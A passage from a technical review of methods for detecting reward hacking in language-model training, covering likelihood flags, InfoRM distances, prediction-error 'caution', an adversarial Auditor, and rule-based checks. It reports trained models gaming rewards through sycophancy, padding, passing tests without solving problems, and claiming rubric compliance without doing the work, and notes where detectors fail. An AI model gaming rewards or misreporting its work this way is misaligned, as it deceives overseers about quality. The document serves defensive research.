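A likelihood is always conditional on some text, which the developer has to choose. Yoon and colleagues studied requests with added constraints, such as including exactly five numbers, where a program checks only the constraint. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a substantive explanation when given only the request, and three language-model judges rated it 9.33 out of 10. With the five-number constraint added, it answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but which the judges rated 2.00.

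Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the check leaves out. For a request $x$, constraint $c$ and response $y$, the rule in logarithmic form is

$$\log p(y\mid x,c)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(c\mid x,y)-\log p(c\mid x)$$

The program's check stands in for $p(c\mid x,y)$, the probability that the response satisfies the constraint. Nothing in the reward corresponds to $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of the response given the request alone. The method therefore removes the constraint from the prompt before computing the response's likelihood under the reference model. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the method scores only the final answer.

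The formula also shows that keeping the constraint in the prompt would make responses that do nothing but satisfy it look more normal. Suppose one in a million ordinary answers to a request would satisfy the constraint by chance. Conditioning on the constraint then raises the total log-likelihood of every response that satisfies it by $\log 10^6$, or 13.8. This adds 0.03 per token to a 400-token answer, but 1.4 per token to a perfunctory 10-token answer.

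Scoring answers without the constraint in the prompt can cause good answers to be flagged. One user asked for definitions of four musical terms in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. A model trained on the program's reward wrote only the four terms, each after the marker, and got 1 out of 10. Another model defined each term after the same marker and got 6. Without the constraint, the marker is very unlikely in both answers, so a threshold based on ordinary answers could flag the better one for following instructions. It is fairer to compare each answer with the reference model's own answer to the constrained prompt, also scored without the constraint. Yoon and colleagues use the likelihood of that answer as a lower limit in CALIF, a training method that rewards likelihoods within a range.

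### Likelihood in trained models

Yoon and colleagues applied the measure to OLMo 3, a publicly released family of language models. They compared three pairs of checkpoints (saved versions of a model). The earlier checkpoint in each pair, which served as the reference model, was trained on preference pairs. The later one was also trained with reinforcement learning using program-checked rewards. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint's responses satisfied more constraints, answered the requests less well and had a lower average log-likelihood given the request alone.

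OLMo 3's reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the constraint reward. The Qwen3 experiment comes closer to isolating it because its reward came only from constraint checks. As the per-token log-likelihood fell from −1.50 to −5.91, the judged quality of the answers fell from 3.98 to 2.16 out of 10.

These quality ratings came from language models, which may favor likely text. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that language-model judges overrated high-likelihood text and underrated low-likelihood text in two tasks, describing data in words and correcting grammar. Such a bias would make likelihood look like a better guide to quality than it is. The bias probably doesn't explain the whole decline, since some of the low-rated answers plainly lack content. When asked to explain a Python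 function without repeating any word more than five times, for example, the trained Qwen3 model wrote only "config".

A larger problem for flagging is that the OLMo 3 results are averages over whole checkpoints, so they don't show whether the unlikely responses are also the low-quality ones. Imagine a checkpoint whose responses all have a per-token log-likelihood of −1 and a quality of 5. After more training, a fifth of the responses drop to a log-likelihood of −6, and a fifth drop to a quality of 1. The averages are now −2 and 4.2, whether or not the same responses dropped on both measures. A flag for low likelihood would have a precision of 100% if they were the same responses and zero if there was no overlap.

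Relationships between averages can run in the opposite direction from relationships within each group, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. Tan and colleagues predicted this pattern between likelihood and reward and found it in their experiments. Validating a flag therefore requires likelihood and quality measurements for the same individual responses. Yoon and colleagues report a few of these. When asked to explain relativistic speed and end every sentence with an emoji, the original Qwen3 model gave an answer with a log-likelihood of −1.25 and a quality of 5. The trained model gave a two-sentence answer with a log-likelihood of −5.05 and a quality of 2. But they chose the example to illustrate the problem, so it can't be used to estimate precision.

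Optimization doesn't always lower likelihood, either. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) examined reasoning models trained with program-checked rewards. When scored by the original base model, their responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for that model's own responses, so they resembled what it was already most likely to write. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that this tendency grew stronger during training. A low-likelihood flag would miss a wrong answer that gets full marks through familiar-looking reasoning.

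The contrast with OLMo 3 probably has two causes. Unusual formatting constraints push a policy toward text that the reference model wouldn't write, while the reference model often already produces solutions to reasoning problems. Yoon and colleagues also removed part of the prompt before scoring, which lowers the likelihood of text written to satisfy that part.

Correct solutions can also be unlikely under the reference model. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) ranked sampled solutions by their probability under the initial model and tracked how the probability of the correct ones changed. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, was more likely to raise the probability of correct solutions that were already probable, and it seldom raised the probability of the rarest ones. Flagging low-likelihood outputs would put those rare correct solutions at a further disadvantage.

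### Support in the reward model's training data

Likelihood under the reference model shows how typical a response is of the original policy, but a reward model's accuracy depends on the data it was trained on. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates likelihood under the reward model's training data. Its reward model retains next-token prediction and is trained to both predict and score the responses in the preference data. A response counts as unsupported if any of its tokens has a probability below 1 in 10,000.

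A test of the idea paired responses from throughout a reinforcement learning run with the starting model's responses to the same prompts. It then measured how often the proxy reward model and an 8-billion-parameter gold model preferred the same response in each pair.

| Run | Agreement on supported responses | Agreement on unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% |
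| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% |

The proxy was clearly less reliable on unsupported responses, but it was still right more often than not. Training pushes the policy toward responses that the proxy prefers. If the proxy preferred the policy's response in nearly every pair, then that response was better than the starting model's whenever the proxy was right. On that assumption, about 58% of the unsupported responses in the first run were improvements. Flagging every unsupported response as an exploit would then have given a precision of about 42% and missed the roughly 24% of supported responses that were worse than the starting model's.

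Length may account for part of the gap. If each token of a good answer has a 0.1% chance of falling below the threshold, the rule flags about 10% of good 100-token answers and 39% of good 500-token answers. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy's responses grew almost to the maximum length. Unsupported responses also became more common during training, so the two groups differ in how heavily optimized they were.

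The choice of threshold also affects how well the rule works. Dai and colleagues used the rule during training, giving unsupported tokens a very low value and leaving the others alone. Thresholds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million worked well. The policy improved more slowly at 1 in 1,000, possibly because the rule rejected acceptable tokens, and at 1 in 10 million, perhaps because it let unfamiliar tokens through.

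Their results do show that distance from the starting policy is a poor measure of whether a response falls outside the reward model's training data. Policies trained with the support rule kept improving at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had begun to get worse. In a separate experiment judged by GPT-4o, the support-trained policy beat the starting model in 61.5% of comparisons, while the policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning ended at 46.8%. Many good responses were therefore far from the starting policy but still within the range of the preference data. The method suppresses good answers outside that range along with the exploits.

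### How much a rare answer can be trusted

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) explains mathematically why rare answers are hard to judge. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on responses drawn from the reference model. If a kind of answer makes up a share $p$ of those responses, the root-mean-square error on that kind can be as large as $\varepsilon/\sqrt{p}$ without raising the average above $\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ on a 10-point scale, answers that appear once in 100 samples could be off by 1 point, and answers that appear once in 10,000 could be off by 10, the entire scale. These are upper limits, so the actual errors could be smaller or even zero.

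The same problem limits how well any selection method can do. Huang and colleagues compare a method with an ideal policy $\pi^*$ (here any policy with high true reward) and measure how well the reference model covers that policy's answers:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

If the ideal policy keeps only the reference model's good answers, and these make up a share $p$ of the model's samples, then $C=1/p$. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method using only samples, proxy scores and reference probabilities, there are cases in which the true reward falls short of the ideal by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. In the 10-point example, the shortfall in such cases is at least 0.25 points if good answers appear once in 100 samples, and at least 2.5 points if they appear once in 10,000. In the worst case, a method with only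 this information can't distinguish a rare good answer from a rare overrated one.

This result concerns kinds of answers, so it gives little support to a threshold on the likelihood of a single text. Any particular 400-token answer has a tiny probability, even if half of the reference model's samples are good. $C$ depends on the combined probability of all the good answers, which can't be inferred from the likelihood of one exact wording.

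Huang and colleagues' method limits how strongly a high proxy score can favor an answer, but it does not flag individual responses. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies an answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. In their method, the factor is zero up to a cutoff and then grows linearly, so an extreme score on a rare answer has less influence.

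They tested the method on grade-school math problems with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft language model, drawing up to 8,192 samples per problem. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference model, while their method left it roughly unchanged (+0.9%, with a margin of error about as large). With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and their method raised it by 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

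Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, nevertheless argue that the method is too conservative (Block is an author of both papers). In their view, it blocks better answers that are only slightly out of distribution because it penalizes all unusual responses equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. Their alternative uses the reward model's internal features to estimate a separate uncertainty for each response.

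## Unusual features inside the reward model

A reward model computes a vector at every layer, and the last-layer uncertainty estimate uses only one of them. The numbers in these vectors, called features, contain much more information than the final score. Suppose, to simplify, that a score is the sum of two features, one that rises with relevant detail and one that rises with a warm tone. Answers with features (3, 1) and (0, 4) both score 4. If nearly all ordinary answers have a tone feature between 0 and 2, the second answer is unusual, but its score doesn't show this.

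The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that developers can't keep up by monitoring one visible flaw at a time, such as excess length, and presents internal states as a more general source of evidence. Detectors that use internal states differ mainly in their baseline for normal states and in whether they are trained on examples of exploits.

### Distance from the SFT responses

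Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a detector on a reward model called InfoRM. A standard reward model computes the score directly from its full internal vector. InfoRM first compresses the vector to 128 or 256 numbers, adds random noise and computes the score from the result, $s$. Its training maximizes

$$\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)-\kappa\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

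The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry fit. The second penalizes the information $s$ carries about the response. The penalty would be zero if $s$ had the same standard normal distribution for every response, but $s$ would then contain no information about the text. Training therefore tends to keep information that helps predict preferences and discard the rest. Setting $\kappa$ to 0.1 worked best.

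To set up the detector, a developer computes $s$ for a sample of SFT responses and takes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new response is

$$d^2=(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

If the SFT vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution with $k$ features, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. The response's p-value is then $p=1-F_k(d^2)$, where $F_k$ is the cumulative chi-squared distribution. This is the share of SFT responses at least that far from the mean. The detector flags a response if $p$ is below 0.01.

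Take two uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variances of 4 and 0.25. With two features, the p-value is simply $e^{-d^2/2}$.

| Response | Straight-line distance | $d^2$ | p-value | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 4/4 + 4/0.25 = 17 | 0.0002 | Yes |
| (4, 0) | 4.0 | 16/4 + 0 = 4 | 0.135 | No |

The response at (4, 0) is farther from the mean in a straight line than the one at (2, 2), but it is only two standard deviations out on a feature that varies a lot. The response at (2, 2) is four standard deviations out on a feature that hardly varies. The threshold for $d^2$ rises with the number of features, from 9.2 for two features to about 168 for 128 features. With 128 features, the average SFT response has a $d^2$ of 128.

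Miao and colleagues tested the distance with four language models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 15 datasets, including general instructions, factual questions and safety prompts. For every combination of model and dataset, exploits lay much farther from the SFT mean than the trained policy's other responses, which stayed close to the SFT responses. One exploit answered a question about weird Christmas traditions with three examples followed by a long run of holiday wishes. Another explained which soil suits a cactus, then gave instructions for moving a succulent outdoors.

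The test should in theory flag 1% of SFT responses, but the actual rate could be higher because the procedure drops the reference responses farthest from the mean to make the rest look more like a normal distribution. The test would probably flag many of the dropped responses. The procedure also passes the vectors through an additional mapping that makes exploits stand out more. The plots suggest a low false positive rate for good responses from a trained policy but don't quantify it.

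### What the InfoRM experiments can support

GPT-4 produced the exploit labels in these experiments. Its prompt contained a query, a response and a list of three faults: severe repetition, refusing a harmless request out of excessive caution, and straying far from the question. GPT-4 answered yes, no or invalid. It didn't receive the proxy reward, so a "yes" means the response has one of these faults, not that the reward model overrated it.

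The list also leaves out many exploits. A fluent answer built on a false claim has none of the three faults, so GPT-4 would label it normal even if the reward model had overrated it. If its features were ordinary too, the plots would show this missed exploit as a good response correctly left unflagged. The listed faults also change a text a lot, which probably makes them easier to detect than most exploits.

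The result also depends on InfoRM's compression. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in a standard reward model's features were often not exploits, and they conclude that the method works only with InfoRM. The type of distance also matters. In a comparison on one model and one dataset, exploits and normal responses overlapped heavily in straight-line distance. Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of vectors, was close to zero for all responses.

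A developer with a standard reward model could still use InfoRM as a separate detector. Miao and colleagues trained some policies against a standard reward model and used InfoRM only to examine the outputs, and the exploits still stood out. Using InfoRM this way requires training a second reward model and running it on every response. Miao and colleagues also use the share of flagged responses to monitor training, and the distance as a penalty.

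The distance is closely related to the Laplace estimate of a reward model's uncertainty, with $\Sigma$ in place of the matrix of differences within preference pairs. Miao and colleagues argue that the two matrices are nearly proportional. For a preference pair with vectors $s_w$ and $s_l$,

$$\mathbb E\big[(s_w-s_l)(s_w-s_l)^\top\big]=\mathbb E[s_ws_w^\top]+\mathbb E[s_ls_l^\top]-\mathbb E[s_ws_l^\top]-\mathbb E[s_ls_w^\top]$$

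If both responses come from the SFT distribution, have mean zero and are independent, the last two terms vanish and the rest equals $2\Sigma$.

The two responses' feature vectors are unlikely to be independent, because both responses answer the same prompt. A feature that depends mostly on the prompt, such as its topic, has similar values in both vectors and largely cancels in the difference, so the Laplace estimate assigns it very high uncertainty. But if the feature varies widely across SFT responses to different prompts, even a large value adds little to the Mahalanobis distance. The detector could then treat a response as ordinary when the reward model has almost no basis for scoring it.

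### Prediction error

Yu and colleagues measure unfamiliarity without assuming a normal distribution. Their method, caution, reverses a reinforcement learning technique called curiosity, which gives an agent extra reward in situations where a neural network predicts poorly, since poor predictions suggest that the situation is new. Caution instead lowers a response's score when the predictions are poor.

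The network has to predict the vector $h(x,y)$ that a frozen reward model computes at an intermediate layer, the tenth in the main experiments. A developer samples ordinary responses from the language model and trains a second network, $P$, to reproduce $h$ from the text. The uncertainty about a new response is the prediction error:

$$\alpha(x,y)=\lVert P(x,y)-h(x,y)\rVert^2$$

Because $P$ has trained only on typical responses, its error should be larger on unusual ones. Training $P$ requires prompts and sampled responses but no preference labels, and computing the error takes about as much compute as computing a reward. Best-of-N selection then combines the reward with the error, after rescaling both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, from 0 (reward only) to 1 (error only).

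In the experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each problem. Accuracy was the share of problems where the selected answer was correct. The predictor trained only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. MATH-500 has harder math, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning.

| Answer selected from 512 | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
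| Highest reward | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Best combination of reward and caution | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Lowest prediction error, ignoring reward | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, accuracy when selecting by reward alone peaked at 79.3%, then declined as the number of samples grew. Caution prevented most of the decline and raised the peak to 82.6%. On the other two datasets, ignoring the reward worked best. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy with reward alone fell from 17.3% to 1.7% at 512 samples, where the highest-scoring answer was almost always wrong. Many methods that gave such a reward less weight would have helped, so these gains are weak evidence that caution identifies exploits.

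Comparing two prediction targets provides stronger evidence that the reward model's features matter. Yu and colleagues also trained the predictor to reproduce the output of a network with random weights, a common choice in curiosity research. On GSM8K with $\lambda=0.8$, accuracy at 512 samples was 74.9% with the random network and 81.0% with the reward model's features, compared with 71.2% for reward alone in that experiment.

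Predictors with the reward model's own architecture had about half the training error of simpler ones, but their detection accuracy at 512 samples was lower, at 78.4–80.2% compared with 81.3–82.2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a very accurate predictor also reproduces the features of unusual responses, so its error no longer separates them from ordinary ones.

Caution responds partly to formatting. The prompt required the model to put its final number on a line after four hash marks. On one word problem whose correct answer is 100, a long, step-by-step solution gave 50 and left out the required line. The reward model ranked it first among 1,000 responses, and adding caution dropped it to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the missing line probably explains the change. A very short program could check for that line, so comparing caution with such a program would show how much caution adds. Caution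 might also assign a large error to a correct solution without the line, and flagging that solution would be a false alarm unless the format matters to the user.

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution helps in a simplified setting. Split a response's features into a familiar part $v$ and an unfamiliar part $u$. True quality depends only on $v$, but the proxy reward also responds to $u$:

$$r^*(y)=a\cdot v,\qquad r(y)=a\cdot v+b\cdot u$$

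Suppose the features are normally distributed and the two terms of the proxy vary independently, with standard deviations $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_u$. Best-of-N then achieves a fraction $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma_u^2/\sigma_v^2}$ of the greatest possible gain in true quality. If the two standard deviations are equal, the fraction is 71%, no matter how many responses the developer draws. The predictor has learned nothing about $u$, so its error roughly measures the size of $u$. Subtracting enough of that error from the proxy limits the shortfall to a fixed amount. Since the greatest possible gain grows with $N$, the fraction lost shrinks toward zero.

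This setting assumes that unfamiliar features never make a response better, so penalizing them carries little risk. A good answer that takes a new approach would violate this assumption and be penalized along with the exploits.

Caution ranks responses but sets no threshold for flagging them. A developer could set one by measuring the predictor's error on typical responses it wasn't trained on, then flagging new responses whose error is above the 99th percentile. As with Mahalanobis distance, the 1% false positive rate would apply only to responses like those in the sample.

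### Training on presumed exploits

Mahalanobis distance and caution are both fitted only to ordinary responses. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on examples of exploits as well. The detector, called the Auditor, is a small neural network that takes the reward model's feature vector from just before the final score and outputs $A$, the estimated probability that the response is genuine.

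The exploits come from a second model, the Hacker. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, and reinforcement learning trains it to maximize

$$r(x,y)+\lambda_A\log A(x,y)$$

minus a KL penalty. The logarithm is −0.1 if the Auditor gives a response a 90% chance of being genuine and −4.6 if it gives a 1% chance. The Hacker therefore learns to write high-reward responses that the Auditor accepts, and the Auditor trains on the results. It also keeps training on up to 1,000 earlier responses that it had trouble detecting.

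Some of the Hacker's high-reward responses may simply be good, so Beigi and colleagues need a way to choose which ones to treat as exploits. They compare each response with the preference pair for the same prompt. If $h_w$, $h_l$ and $h$ are the feature vectors of the preferred response, the rejected response and the Hacker's response, then

$$C=\cos(h_w-h_l,\;h-h_l),\qquad G=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{r(x,y)-r(x,y_w)}{|r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)|}\right),\qquad S=(1-C)\,G$$

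$C$ is close to 1 if the Hacker's response differs from the rejected response in the same direction as the preferred response does. $G$ measures how far the Hacker's reward exceeds the preferred response's, relative to the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses. A response with a high $S$ becomes a training example of an exploit.

For example, suppose the rejected response has features (0, 0) and a reward of 1, and the preferred response has features (1, 0) and a reward of 2. Two Hacker responses each have a reward of 4, so $G=2$ for both. The response with features (3, 1) has $C=0.95$ and $S=0.10$. The response with features (1, 3) has $C=0.32$ and $S=1.37$, so it is much more likely to be used as a training example.

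The score $S$ can flag real improvements and miss exploits. If raters preferred one answer because it was more polite and the Hacker wrote a more accurate one, the improvement may lie in a different direction from the raters' preference and produce a high $S$. Padding may lie in the preferred direction and produce a low $S$ if raters mildly preferred longer answers. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that exploits aligned with the preference direction may require other methods.

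The genuine examples are preferred responses from the original preference data, which Beigi and colleagues checked against a ground-truth measure for each task. The Auditor is therefore only partly label-free. Nobody has to rate the Hacker's responses, but the developer needs an objective measure of quality for the genuine ones, and much open-ended writing has no such measure.

Comparing ways to choose the exploit examples shows how much $C$ and $G$ each contribute. The experiments covered sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), excess length, and code gaming (passing tests without solving the problem). The measure is the AUC, the probability that the Auditor gives a random genuine response a higher score than a random exploit, which is 0.5 for a useless detector.

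| How the Hacker's responses became exploit examples | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Direction only ($C$) | 0.70 |
| No filter | 0.74 |
| Excess reward only ($G$) | 0.78 |
| Check against a task-specific measure | 0.80 |
| Full score ($S$) | 0.82 |

Most of the score's effectiveness comes from excess reward, and filtering by direction alone is worse than not filtering at all. The full score did at least as well as a task-specific check of each exploit, which supports using the score where no such check exists.

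The Auditor might have learned only to recognize the direction used to pick its training examples. To test this, Beigi and colleagues assembled genuine responses that aligned poorly with the preference direction and exploits that aligned well. The Auditor's AUC fell only slightly, to 0.79, while the AUC of an Auditor trained on examples chosen by direction alone fell to 0.57.

### Genuine and exploitative responses with equal rewards

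To test the Auditor on high-reward responses alone, Beigi and colleagues collected 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with a proxy reward above 0.85, and compared the two groups' average scores.

| Score | Genuine responses | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, judging from the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The reward model's features therefore contained information about exploits that was missing from its score, and the Auditor separated the groups more clearly than GPT-4 did. But the genuine responses came from the preference data, not from an optimized policy. The Auditor was trained on the same contrast, so it may have partly learned to tell preference data from an optimized policy's output. In use, the flag has to separate a policy's good responses from its exploits, but this test included no good responses from a policy.

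Beigi and colleagues also report false positive rates of 4.4–6.8% and miss rates of 5.2–8.6%. These rates can't come from the same test data as the AUCs. For code gaming, the false positive rate was 5.6% and the miss rate 5.2%, so the Auditor scored 94.4% of genuine responses above its threshold and 94.8% of exploits below it. A random genuine response and a random exploit would both be on the correct side with probability 0.944 × 0.948 = 0.895. The genuine one would then have the higher score, so the AUC would have to be at least 0.895, but the reported AUC is 0.84. The sycophancy and length results conflict in the same way. The error rates probably describe an easier set of responses, and the false positive rate on harder ones could be considerably higher.

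Equal groups also don't reflect how uneven the mixture can be in practice. In a plotted sample of responses with rewards above 0.85, sycophancy had 74 exploits and 32 genuine responses, while code gaming had 303 exploits and 2 genuine responses. Flagging every response in the code sample would have given a precision of 99%, and two genuine responses are far too few to estimate a false positive rate.

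### Gating the reward

Once the Auditor is trained, Beigi and colleagues freeze it and use its output to scale the reward of a new policy:

$$r_{\text{gated}}(x,y)=r(x,y)\,A(x,y)^\gamma$$

They set $\gamma$ to 2 for sycophancy and length and to 3 for code gaming. With $\gamma=2$, a response with $A=0.9$ keeps 81% of its reward, and one with $A=0.2$ keeps 4%. Among high-reward responses, genuine ones kept about 80% of their reward on average, and exploits kept 5–7%.

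The formula makes sense only for positive rewards. If an exploit has a raw score of −2 and $A^\gamma=0.01$, gating raises its reward to −0.02. The zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary, so developers need to rescale the reward before gating it.

Gating greatly reduced exploits in all three tasks. For comparison, Beigi and colleagues also used the Hacker's responses to retrain the reward model and then ran reinforcement learning without an Auditor. The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model were:

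| Measure | SFT model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Retrained reward model | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average summary length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Code gaming rate | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The gated policy kept nearly all the benefits of ordinary reinforcement learning. Its helpfulness score was 78.6, compared with 79.2 for the ordinary policy and 44.8 for the SFT model. It also solved slightly more programming problems on held-out tests (38.4%, up from 37.1%). If the Auditor had suppressed most good responses, these scores should have fallen.

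Gating considerably changed the order of genuine high-reward responses, with a rank correlation of 0.58–0.75 between their original and gated rewards. Raising $\gamma$ further kept reducing exploits but began to suppress good responses.

Auditors are better at detecting a new kind of exploit when it is similar to those they were trained on. Auditors trained on sycophancy detected excess length, and vice versa, with an AUC of 0.75–0.77. When Auditors were trained on code gaming and tested on other exploits, or the reverse, the AUC was only 0.55–0.62, not much better than chance.

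## Rules for length, repetition, formatting and test tampering

Many exploits are easy to describe without looking inside the reward model. Once someone has noticed padding, repeated text or a rewritten test file, a developer can write a rule for it, and anyone can check why the rule flagged a response. But good responses can also be long, repetitive or full of lists, so a rule may flag them by mistake.

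### Writing the rules

| Rule | What the program computes | A good response it could flag |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Tokens in the response, divided by the median for reference-model answers to the same prompt | A complete answer to a question that the reference model answers too briefly |
| Repetition | Different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) as a share of all n-grams | Song lyrics with a refrain |
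| Formatting | List items, headings and bold passages per 100 words | Assembly instructions in numbered steps |
| Stock phrases | Matches with a list of phrases, such as "this fully answers the question" | A full derivation that ends with such a phrase |
| Test edits | Differences between the test files and saved originals | A correct program, if the model deleted the tests after passing them |
| Held-out tests | Whether a program passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones | An honest attempt that misses one unusual case |

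The length rule compares answers to the same prompt because 400 tokens is normal for explaining photosynthesis but too long for naming the capital of France. As with caution, the upper limit can be the 99th percentile of length among fresh reference answers. The rule also needs a lower limit because an exploit can be a single word, such as the answer "config" that Yoon and colleagues found.

For repetition, a common choice is the share of distinct bigrams, or pairs of consecutive words:

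$$\text{distinct}_2(y)=\frac{\text{number of different bigrams in } y}{\text{total number of bigrams in } y}$$

The invented answer "Blot the stain, then rinse it. Then rinse it. Then rinse it." has 12 words and therefore 11 bigrams, ignoring capitals and punctuation. "Then rinse" and "rinse it" occur three times each, "it then" occurs twice, and "blot the", "the stain" and "stain then" occur once each. The ratio of different bigrams to total bigrams is therefore 6/11, or 0.55. The first sentence alone has five bigrams, all different, so its ratio is 1.

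The ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common word pairs such as "of the" recur. A limit chosen for 50-word answers would flag many good 1,000-word answers. Computing the ratio for every stretch of 100 words and keeping the lowest value avoids this problem and also catches a repetitive passage inside an otherwise normal answer.

### When longer or more formatted answers are better

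Length was an early example of how much a policy can gain from a superficial feature. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three tasks and compared rewards before and after training for answers of similar length. In web question answering, only 2% of the reward gain remained when they held length constant. They then replaced the reward model with a reward for approaching a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting answers to those of the supervised fine-tuned model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward.

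But length alone doesn't explain that result. The longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% of comparisons, even though these answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-trained policy. Training for length must have changed the answers in other ways too.

Some newer reward models have the opposite bias and favor shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models could pick a correct solution to a grade-school math problem over an incorrect one when one of the two was verbose. The verbose rewrites were at least two to three times as long as the originals. A DeBERTa reward model picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was the verbose one and 50% when it was the concise one. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from AllenAI, the figures were 56% and 81%. A policy trained against the Llama model might learn to leave out useful steps,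 and an upper limit on length wouldn't catch that.

People usually dislike length that adds nothing. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length. Reward models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, but people preferred it in only 33.7% of the pairs where they had a clear preference. So even when the lengthening was artificial, a rule that flagged every longer answer would have been wrong in about a third of those pairs.

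Ordinary training lengthens answers with both useful content and padding. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical questions and used GPT-5.4 to compare its answers with the starting model's. When the model was rewarded only for covering a list of desired points, its answers grew from an average of 2,432 characters to 9,195 and won 3.1% of comparisons. When the reward also counted the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct, answers averaged 3,533 characters, still longer than the starting model's, and won 68.0%.

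A higher length limit would separate those two policies, but the same limit may not work elsewhere. On science questions, the reward for coverage alone produced answers 1.7 times as long as the starting model's, and they still won 38.6% of comparisons. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that quality can fall as coverage rises partly because longer answers make more claims, and each additional claim could be wrong.

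Length can also track quality among answers to the same question without tracking it between models. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six configurations of two language models answer 24 exam questions. Within a question, longer answers tended to score higher, with median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74, because they covered more of what the question required. But one model's answers were 2.3 times as long as the other's, and the two models' average scores were almost the same, 0.868 and 0.875. If training makes a policy wordier but not worse, a length rule based on the reference model's answers will flag it for a change of style.

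Answers can also be too short. HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, deducts points for every character beyond 2,000. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system, reports that the system's answers under 2,000 characters scored worst, at 0.47, because they left out required content, while those of 4,000–5,000 characters scored 0.71. The deduction for 4,500 characters is only about 0.07, so the longer answers score much higher even if the deduction still has to be subtracted from the 0.71.

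The case against formatting is even weaker. In 2,500 preference pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined from a dataset used to train reward models, annotators chose the response with a structured format, such as a list, 65.5% of the time when only one response had one. In the controlled pairs, reward models' preferences about structure differed from people's only about 15% of the time, the lowest rate of the five features tested. Retraining the models to penalize lists raised that disagreement from 12.6% to 17.3%, although with about 100 pairs the increase is within the margin of error. A count of list items is therefore poor evidence against a single response unless the prompt clearly calls for prose.

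### Claims of compliance in *OPD Before RL*

Phrase matching worked much better in a case where the exploit was the phrases themselves. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on science questions, each with a rubric of weighted criteria. A language-model judge, Qwen3-32B, marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

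They compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning. In the SFT recipe, a larger teacher model was given the rubric and told to maximize the score, and the student learned to imitate the teacher's answers. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers without the rubric and learned to match the next-token probabilities of a teacher that had the rubric.

During reinforcement learning, the SFT-trained model increasingly described a good answer instead of giving one. One question asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, under a spacing constraint. The model wrote that it had derived the formula, that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this response full marks, while the distilled model's response, which contained actual formulas, scored 0.648.

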